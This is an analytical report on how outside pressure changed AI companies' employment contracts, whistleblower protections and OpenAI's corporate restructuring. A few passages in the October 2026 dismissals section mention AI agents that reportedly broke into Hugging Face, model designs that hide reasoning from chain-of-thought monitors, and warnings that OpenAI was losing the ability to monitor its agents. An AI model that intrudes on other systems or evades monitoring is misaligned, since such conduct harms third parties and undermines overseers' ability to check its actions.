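In the economists' model of activist campaigns, a company concedes when it expects conceding to hurt it less than refusing. OpenAI lost very little by conceding here. No product or release date depended on the power it gave up, which it said it had never used. That power might not have held up in court, since Barnes had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Hilton pointed out that enforcing such an agreement would also have looked extremely bad.

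The expected harm was much larger, because OpenAI's current employees could leave for a competitor. They held the same kind of units under the same papers, and they had just learned that the company could cancel those units, which made up most of their pay, or stop them from selling them. The signed pages made this harm more likely because OpenAI could not blame a junior official or a misunderstanding. The next leak could also contradict any statement the company made, and OpenAI could not be sure what else Piper had.

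### What OpenAI kept

The message of 23 May left former staff in different positions. Some received a notice that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Barnes pointed out that under the original contract only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, so it was unclear whether an email was legally binding. One person who had left in the company's early years got an email lifting the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask for permission before telling anyone about the release.

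*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only five people who had publicly reported being released and suggested that many others had not been. Piper replied beneath the post that she was confident OpenAI had retracted the contract widely. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, except people with mutual agreements. She said those who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it but could get a release by asking. She named Sutskever as one person with a mutual agreement and thought that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably had them too. The exception for mutual agreements may therefore have covered few people, but some of them were among those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

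Ordinary confidentiality duties also remained, and these probably restrict criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did. Barnes explained that they cover anything an employee observed inside the company, so the clause had mattered only for criticism based on public information. Even Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Former staff could now criticize OpenAI's safety work, but they could not reveal the internal facts that would support their criticism. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees complained publicly about restrictions on speaking out, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described.

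OpenAI's control over share sales took longer to change. Piper had called on the company to promise not to exclude anyone from selling for refusing to sign or for criticising it. OpenAI had answered only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, without saying how much they could sell. On 11 June CNBC reported that former staff were worried about this. Within two weeks OpenAI told shareholders that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Best of AI, a site that summarises news articles, adds that the company gave up a power to force people to sell their units back and stopped excluding people who worked for competitors, but that current staff would still have priority if a sale was oversubscribed.

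The new rules stayed in place after press coverage faded. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the terms of its latest tender offer after criticism of earlier ones. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that both current and former employees planned to take part in a sale of about $6 billion. OpenAI still decides when a sale takes place. In July 2026, Ho, a former researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity, a huge share of his wealth that he could not yet sell.

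### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. They came to light later in 2024, when Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that the company had asked employees to sign them and never to mention that they had. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that everyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

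McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of clearly forbade it. McCandlish then wrote that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and that the company would continue to honour mutual ones. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, published the text of his agreement. The table compares it with OpenAI's standard form.

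| | OpenAI's standard form | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaver would lose by refusing | Vested units, or the chance to sell them | A cash payment |
| Who promised not to disparage | The leaver | Both sides |
| Secrecy | The leaver had to keep the terms secret | Both sides had to keep the terms and existence secret |
| Legal advice | OpenAI resisted requests for more time to get it | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer |
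| Release | By a message to former staff | In full, after Nanda asked |

Nanda could have refused to sign and kept everything he had already earned, so his agreement was much less coercive than OpenAI's. He had no equity that Anthropic could threaten, so his case can't confirm what McCandlish wrote about equity. Anthropic's secrecy was just as effective as OpenAI's, and kept the agreements out of public view for about two years after he left. McCandlish said Anthropic would keep honouring mutual clauses like Nanda's, yet the company released him when he asked. Other former staff with mutual agreements may also be able to get released, but they would have to know that they can ask.

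If Anthropic began its review on 1 June, Habryka's later post cannot have prompted it. The review would have started nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, which suggests that Anthropic checked its own contracts after seeing what happened to OpenAI. But Anthropic is the only source for the date. There is a stronger case that Habryka's post prompted the public admission and the permission to speak, since Anthropic had offered neither while OpenAI was in the news. McCandlish ended his reply by asking readers to keep up the pressure on Anthropic and other developers.

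## Open letters, complaints and the treatment of employees who warn

In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which freed them to criticise the company but not to reveal what they had learned inside it. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more freedom to speak. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that they have no duty to tell the public, and that until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

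Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which supports their claim that they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of one of the companies to sign by name, and he later published his own exit agreement with Anthropic. The leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

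### What the signatories wanted

They called on companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay or equity that a person has already earned.
2. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
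3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should release no more confidential information than necessary, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. A company could therefore make public leaks less likely by adopting the second principle. But the letter doesn't specify who decides that a process has failed. An employee who has lost an internal argument may sincerely think it has, and few employers would agree in advance to accept that judgment.

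Existing law offered the signatories little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal activity. Suppose an engineer believes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the engineer has no violation to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when they come from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

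Platformer was sympathetic to the signatories but did not think they had made a strong case. It found surprisingly little in the letter about what safe development would look like, and only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. The signatories said their agreements stopped them from saying more. That may well be true, but the letter would have looked much the same if they had little to reveal.

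OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, but it did not adopt the four principles.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Because AI risks are often legal, another group of OpenAI whistleblowers challenged the legality of the company's contracts rather than its technology. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in July 2024 the *Washington Post* published their letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler.

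The whistleblowers objected to four features of OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. The ban on disparagement made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards Congress created for people who report securities fraud.

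They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on a contract's wording without showing that it silenced anybody. It has also applied the rule to private companies. In September 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards.

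This case was much easier to prove than one about the dangers of AI, but winning it would have achieved less because the rule protects only reports about securities law. An employee's safety concern would qualify only if it also suggested that OpenAI had, for example, misled its investors.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa with a long record of defending whistleblowers, took up the complaint. On 1 August 2024 he asked Sam Altman in a letter for the company's current agreements so that he could check whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions. In response to the complaint, OpenAI said publicly that its whistleblower policy already protected employees' right to make disclosures, and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

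In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which tells staff that they may report to government agencies. The policy addresses the complaint's main objection and came about two months after Grassley's letter, so the complaint and the senator probably helped bring it about. How much they changed is harder to judge because OpenAI had not published the earlier version. The SEC keeps complaints confidential unless they lead to enforcement, so the public can't see what it did with this one.

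### What developers did about the principles

The letter can't have caused the first steps towards its first principle, since OpenAI began releasing former staff in May and Anthropic dates its own review to 1 June. The signatories had objected to interference with "any vested economic benefit", so the letter may have contributed to OpenAI's later change to its share-sale rules, but CNBC's reporting on those rules is a more direct explanation.

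On the second principle, OpenAI could cite an anonymous hotline, but it had announced the hotline in March 2024, after an inquiry into the board's brief removal of Altman, so this was not a concession to the letter either. The hotline also does only part of what the signatories wanted, which was a process that reaches regulators and an independent organisation as well as the company, and whose anonymity employees could verify without trusting their employer.

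Outsiders can judge a company's support for open criticism, the third principle, only if they know its rules. In July 2025 more than thirty organisations and experts began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, coordinated the campaign. OpenAI was then the only large developer to have published its full policy, and it had done so nine months earlier, so the campaign did not cause that publication.

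OpenAI's policy protects certain reports made inside the company and to government, but it doesn't contain the fourth principle, a promise not to punish someone who gives confidential information to a newspaper.

### What the law now protects

California's SB 53 turned part of the second principle into a legal duty. Since January 2026, large developers have had to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, send anyone who files a report monthly updates on the response, and inform their directors every quarter. They may not retaliate against a protected employee or use a contract to stop them from reporting to the authorities. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

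These protections are strong but cover few people. The late amendments that Winshell reported limited them to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so these provisions don't protect an engineer in another department who notices a danger by chance.

Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The table compares it with SB 53, based on descriptions from Sayidali and colleagues and from The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

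| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Pending on 5 November 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Dangers they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
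| Other matters they may report | Violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law on AI, and security lapses that could let others steal the technology |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people with authority inside the company | Government, and people inside the company |

Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal standard much better suited to AI, because an employee would not have to predict a catastrophe before speaking up. Courts have applied that standard to government employees for decades. The bill would give people six years to bring a claim and would stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. According to The Legal 500, the bill covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version added them.

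The bill offers no reward for reporting. Given what Dyck and colleagues found about rewards and corporate fraud, a law that only forbids retaliation may bring forward fewer people than its supporters hope. A reward would be hard to design, though, because the government usually pays rewards from money it recovers, and there is nothing to recover from a danger that has not yet caused harm.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley also tried to get his own bill through by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but it did not become law that way. If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Grassley will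 no longer chair the Judiciary Committee in the new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This may not hurt the bill's chances, since it has supporters in both parties.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers' concerns were about some of the company's most closely guarded designs.

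Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In a 2025 paper, the three and their co-authors from several developers argued that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would do more of the reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one.

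Much of what the public knows about the next few weeks comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni told the reporters that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, as OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the inquiry. They used OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, a private messaging app.

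On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, Balesni said, and they found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

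Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with their public statements, which The Indian Express (2026) and Hindustan Times quote.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for the inquiry |
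| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

All three deny that they leaked the story about Astra or gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They argue that the story damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), thinks they had put safety above the company's short-term interests.

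OpenAI responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of honest mistakes. It also praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas. A spokeswoman later said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving the public details.

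Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Somebody had apparently disclosed details of a secret design, and any company would investigate that. Other developers guard the same kind of secret. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, it still excluded model architectures. Speaking out on safety was also common at OpenAI. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for slower development, and OpenAI plainly did not dismiss them all.

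But OpenAI has not shown that the three broke a rule. They say they received nothing in writing, and the company hasn't published the policies it accuses them of violating. Its explanation for firing Wang also seems to have changed. She says she was fired for opening an executive's email, but the spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Wiblin points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI fired all three at the same hour but gave each a different, weak reason, which makes the reasons look like pretexts. A single leak inquiry could explain the simultaneous meetings, but not why the stated reason for dismissing Wang had nothing to do with Greenblatt.

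Both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules and punished them more harshly because the three researchers had become inconvenient. The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, since they may have contained evidence that would have cleared the researchers or confirmed the breaches. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice, which it is, but it was unlikely to reassure a company looking for a leak.

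OpenAI's earlier record is inconclusive. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026, Sayidali and colleagues note, it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Three disputes of this kind in under three years would make a cautious employee nervous, whoever was right in each.

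SB 53 might partly protect the researchers. They probably count as protected employees, and their warnings to managers about monitoring could be protected reports if they reasonably believed that the danger was specific and potentially catastrophic. OpenAI would then have to prove in court that it had legitimate reasons. The law does not cover their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because it protects reports to government and inside the company, not to an outside evaluator. The federal bill has the same gap. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for a route to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", but legislators left it out.

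### The letter from Congress and what followed

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share information about safety. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes their eleven sets of questions. The members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. OpenAI's answers, due by 13 November, would fill most of the gaps in its account.

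Citing the *New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the account is accurate, protection from retaliation would not have helped the two employees, because they were able to raise the right concern with the right people and the executives failed to act on it.

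Casar and his colleagues had no power to compel an answer, because their party was in the minority. That will change in January, when Democrats take over the committees that can issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. OpenAI could ignore the October letter with little risk, but ignoring the same questions from a committee will be much riskier.

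The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside scrutiny. OpenAI did not withdraw, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the access Altman had endorsed in September and would let OpenAI conceal whatever it wanted.

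### Contracts, law and practice since 2024

OpenAI's contracts changed most. The new exit terms were mainly a result of Vox's reporting. The SEC complaint probably contributed to the published policy, which acknowledges that staff may go to the authorities. The Right to Warn letter seems to have had little effect on either.

The letter's influence is easier to see in the law. Its central argument was that a person shouldn't have to identify a crime before warning of a danger, and both SB 53 and the federal bill adopt that principle. Grassley pursued OpenAI over its agreements in 2024 and introduced the federal bill nine months later, so the whistleblowers' case probably influenced him. But of the two measures, only California's, which is narrower, has taken effect so far.

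There is much less evidence of a change in practice. OpenAI's staff argue openly about safety, and hundreds of them signed a public petition by name, whereas in 2024 those still employed there would sign only anonymously. That may be partly because Altman and other executives were saying similar things at the time of the petition. The dismissals show that employees who work closely with outsiders are still in an uncertain position. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI has given its remaining staff little public guidance on which conversations could get them fired.

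## The attorneys general and OpenAI's corporate structure

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more leverage over OpenAI than its researchers, who had few legal rights against their employer and relied mostly on publicity. Both officials supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. OpenAI also wanted to reorganise, which would have been very risky over their objections. In October 2025 they got OpenAI to agree in writing to about twenty conditions.

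### Why the states had a say

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and donors gave it about $137 million in cash. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

American states let their attorneys general act for the public in overseeing charities, because donors lose control of their money once they give it and the people a charity exists to help are often too scattered to sue. In Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that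 do business or hold assets in his state, wherever they are incorporated, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, described the subsidiary's safeguards. The nonprofit managed it, and its duty to the mission took precedence over making a profit. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Because a charity ran the business, the attorneys general could in principle challenge a decision about ChatGPT as a decision by a charity.

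### Three plans in ten months

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to undo most of this. OpenAI (2024) said that AI development had become so expensive that it had to offer investors conventional shares. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. It would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit beside it would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

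OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but gave few details of how (OpenAI, 2025). On 28 October it completed a third version of the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Revision of May 2025 | Recapitalisation of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | Not stated; the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder | The nonprofit would "control" the company, by means not stated | The nonprofit alone |
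| Whose interests come first on safety | Nobody's; directors balance the mission against shareholders' and other interests | Nobody's, unless OpenAI changed the legal default | The mission's |
| Who can stop a model release | The company | The company, unless the nonprofit got a special power | The company, or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Profit caps | Not mentioned; investors would get ordinary shares | Abolished | Abolished; the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if its value soars |

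The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion in October, up from a reported $30 billion in January. Part of the increase came from the rise in OpenAI's value, and part from growth in the nonprofit's share, which had been between 9 and 19 per cent.

### The California memorandum

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with conditions that match nearly all of California's.

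Clause 1 keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California unless their boards' legal duties require a move. Jennings announced no such condition.

The next six clauses deal with control. Under clause 2, the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors as long as the nonprofit holds a special kind of share called Class N. Clauses 3 and 4 give the company the same mission as the nonprofit and oblige it to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the organisation's early years, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Clauses 5 and 6 restate duties the nonprofit's directors already had. Clause 7 lets the nonprofit veto a sale of the company, a change to the company's mission and several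 other steps that could weaken the nonprofit's position.

These powers have two limits. The nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares at any time, which would end its control. The company's founding document also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that investors could use this to remove directors they found too attached to the mission.

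Clause 8 is probably the most valuable. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Without it, the power to appoint directors would have been much weaker than it appears, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance profit against purpose, whoever appoints them. As Not For Private Gain (2025) had explained in a letter that May, the nonprofit could dismiss directors who chose profit, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. The clause doesn't cover lobbying, pricing or other decisions where profit and mission may conflict.

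Clauses 9 to 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit and in effect give it a right of approval over the company's safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though he may attend all of the company board's meetings as an observer. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under clause 11 the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so the attorneys general preserved an existing power that the December plan would have put in doubt. A September 2024 board resolution defines the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the restructuring took effect. Clause 12 commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others, but sets no standard for doing so.

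Under clause 13, the company must give the nonprofit free access to its research, models and staff. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, the nonprofit's board have a second director who serves only on that board. Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but lets that board decide who counts as independent. Clause 16 adds conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors.

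The memorandum also lets Bonta's office keep monitoring the company. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (clause 17), which Delaware law doesn't require of public benefit corporations. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter (clause 18). He gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its rights over directors or a move out of California (clause 19), and he can hire experts to review such a step at the nonprofit's expense (clause 20). A stock market listing requires notice only if it would change control of the company, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on the day the deal closed, Altman called a listing "the most likely path". Clause 21 requires yearly training for people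 who sit on both boards.

Bonta agrees in clause 22 not to object, provided that OpenAI's information was complete and nothing material changed. The remaining clauses are mostly routine legal terms, but clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, clause 27 lets the agreement end only if both sides consent in writing, and Bonta reserves all his rights in clause 28.

Under tripartism, public-interest groups would have access to information, meetings and the courts similar to the regulator's. The campaigners got no such access and still depend on Bonta and Jennings to enforce the terms.

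### Who obtained the concessions

The attorneys general almost certainly determined the October terms. OpenAI accepted them in a signed document. It had a pressing reason to agree, because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The case supports the prediction that developers concede more when they urgently need an approval. Jennings was also well placed to argue over details, because she had been reviewing the plan for a year and had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis.

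Their influence on the reversal of 5 May is likely but less certain. OpenAI wrote that it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two offices, while Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. The statements agree, but both parties had an interest in making them, since Jennings would naturally want credit and OpenAI still needed her approval. Another possible explanation is that some form of nonprofit control would have suited OpenAI's managers anyway. As Not For Private Gain noted, the *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. However, a wish to block Musk wouldn't explain the safety duty, the progress reports or the meetings with Bonta's staff.

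Not For Private Gain sent its first letter to the attorneys general on 17 April 2025, eighteen days before the reversal. It asked them to stop the restructuring and to find out why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. The attorneys general had already been reviewing the restructuring for months, so the letter can't have prompted their reviews, though it may have strengthened their position.

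The campaign's letter of May was more specific, which makes it easier to compare with the outcome:

| What the May letter requested | What the October terms contain |
|---|---|
| A duty to put the mission first in every decision, written into the company's founding document | Such a duty, for safety and security only |
| Power for the nonprofit to dismiss directors and executives | Power to remove directors |
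| Protection of these powers from later amendment | Vetoes for the nonprofit, and notice to the attorneys general |

The resemblance makes it plausible that the campaigners influenced the terms, but a charity lawyer working for either state could have noticed the same gaps. No public record shows who first proposed each clause.

Other groups' influence is harder to trace. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, had pressed Bonta to protect the charity's assets. He later announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". The coalition had wanted him to protect those assets, but doing so is also his job under state law. The coalition may have been among the "civic leaders" OpenAI mentioned without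 naming.

Former employees argued in a brief in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but the judge declined to accept the brief. Former staff probably had more influence by writing to the attorneys general. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed Not For Private Gain's May letter and its later assessment of the deal.

Investors pushed in the other direction, and their demands account for much of what the nonprofit lost. They wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI also needed the consent of Microsoft, its largest outside investor, which received 27 per cent of the new company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. The earlier exclusion of AGI had left the nonprofit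 free not to sell it at all.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California court, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission for profit. He took the dispute to federal court that August and later added Microsoft as a defendant. By the trial in spring 2026, he wanted the court to award well over $100 billion in damages, remove Altman and unwind the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

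Musk lost because he sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he sued in August 2024, the harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that the harm was older. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the verdict form contained only questions about timing. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had misused a charity, and the result neither confirms nor undermines the attorneys general's view of the case.

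Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims. His company xAI has brought a separate appeal against OpenAI in the same court, over trade secrets.

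The verdict can't have influenced the restructuring, because it came almost seven months later, but earlier stages of the case might have. Bonta's office said in October 2025 that its investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would put its start around April 2024, soon after Musk first sued. On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's fraud claims go forward, and OpenAI reversed its plan four days later. The timing in both cases is suggestive but weak evidence, and OpenAI would have been reluctant to credit Musk even if he deserved it. Bonta declined to join the lawsuit. Musk's lawyer announced on the day of the reversal that the case would continue.

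If Musk influenced the structure, he more likely did so as a would-be buyer whom OpenAI's managers wanted to keep out.

### The dispute over the result

Not For Private Gain, which had asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, called the final version "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible" because it put the nonprofit below the business.

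These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups use different baselines. The outcome is much better for the public than the December plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no say in how OpenAI built or released its models. It is worse than the structure OpenAI already had, in which the nonprofit managed the business. The nonprofit now has special authority only over safety, the choice of directors and some major transactions. It has also lost its exclusive claim to AGI, so it can no longer decide that AGI should not be a commercial product.

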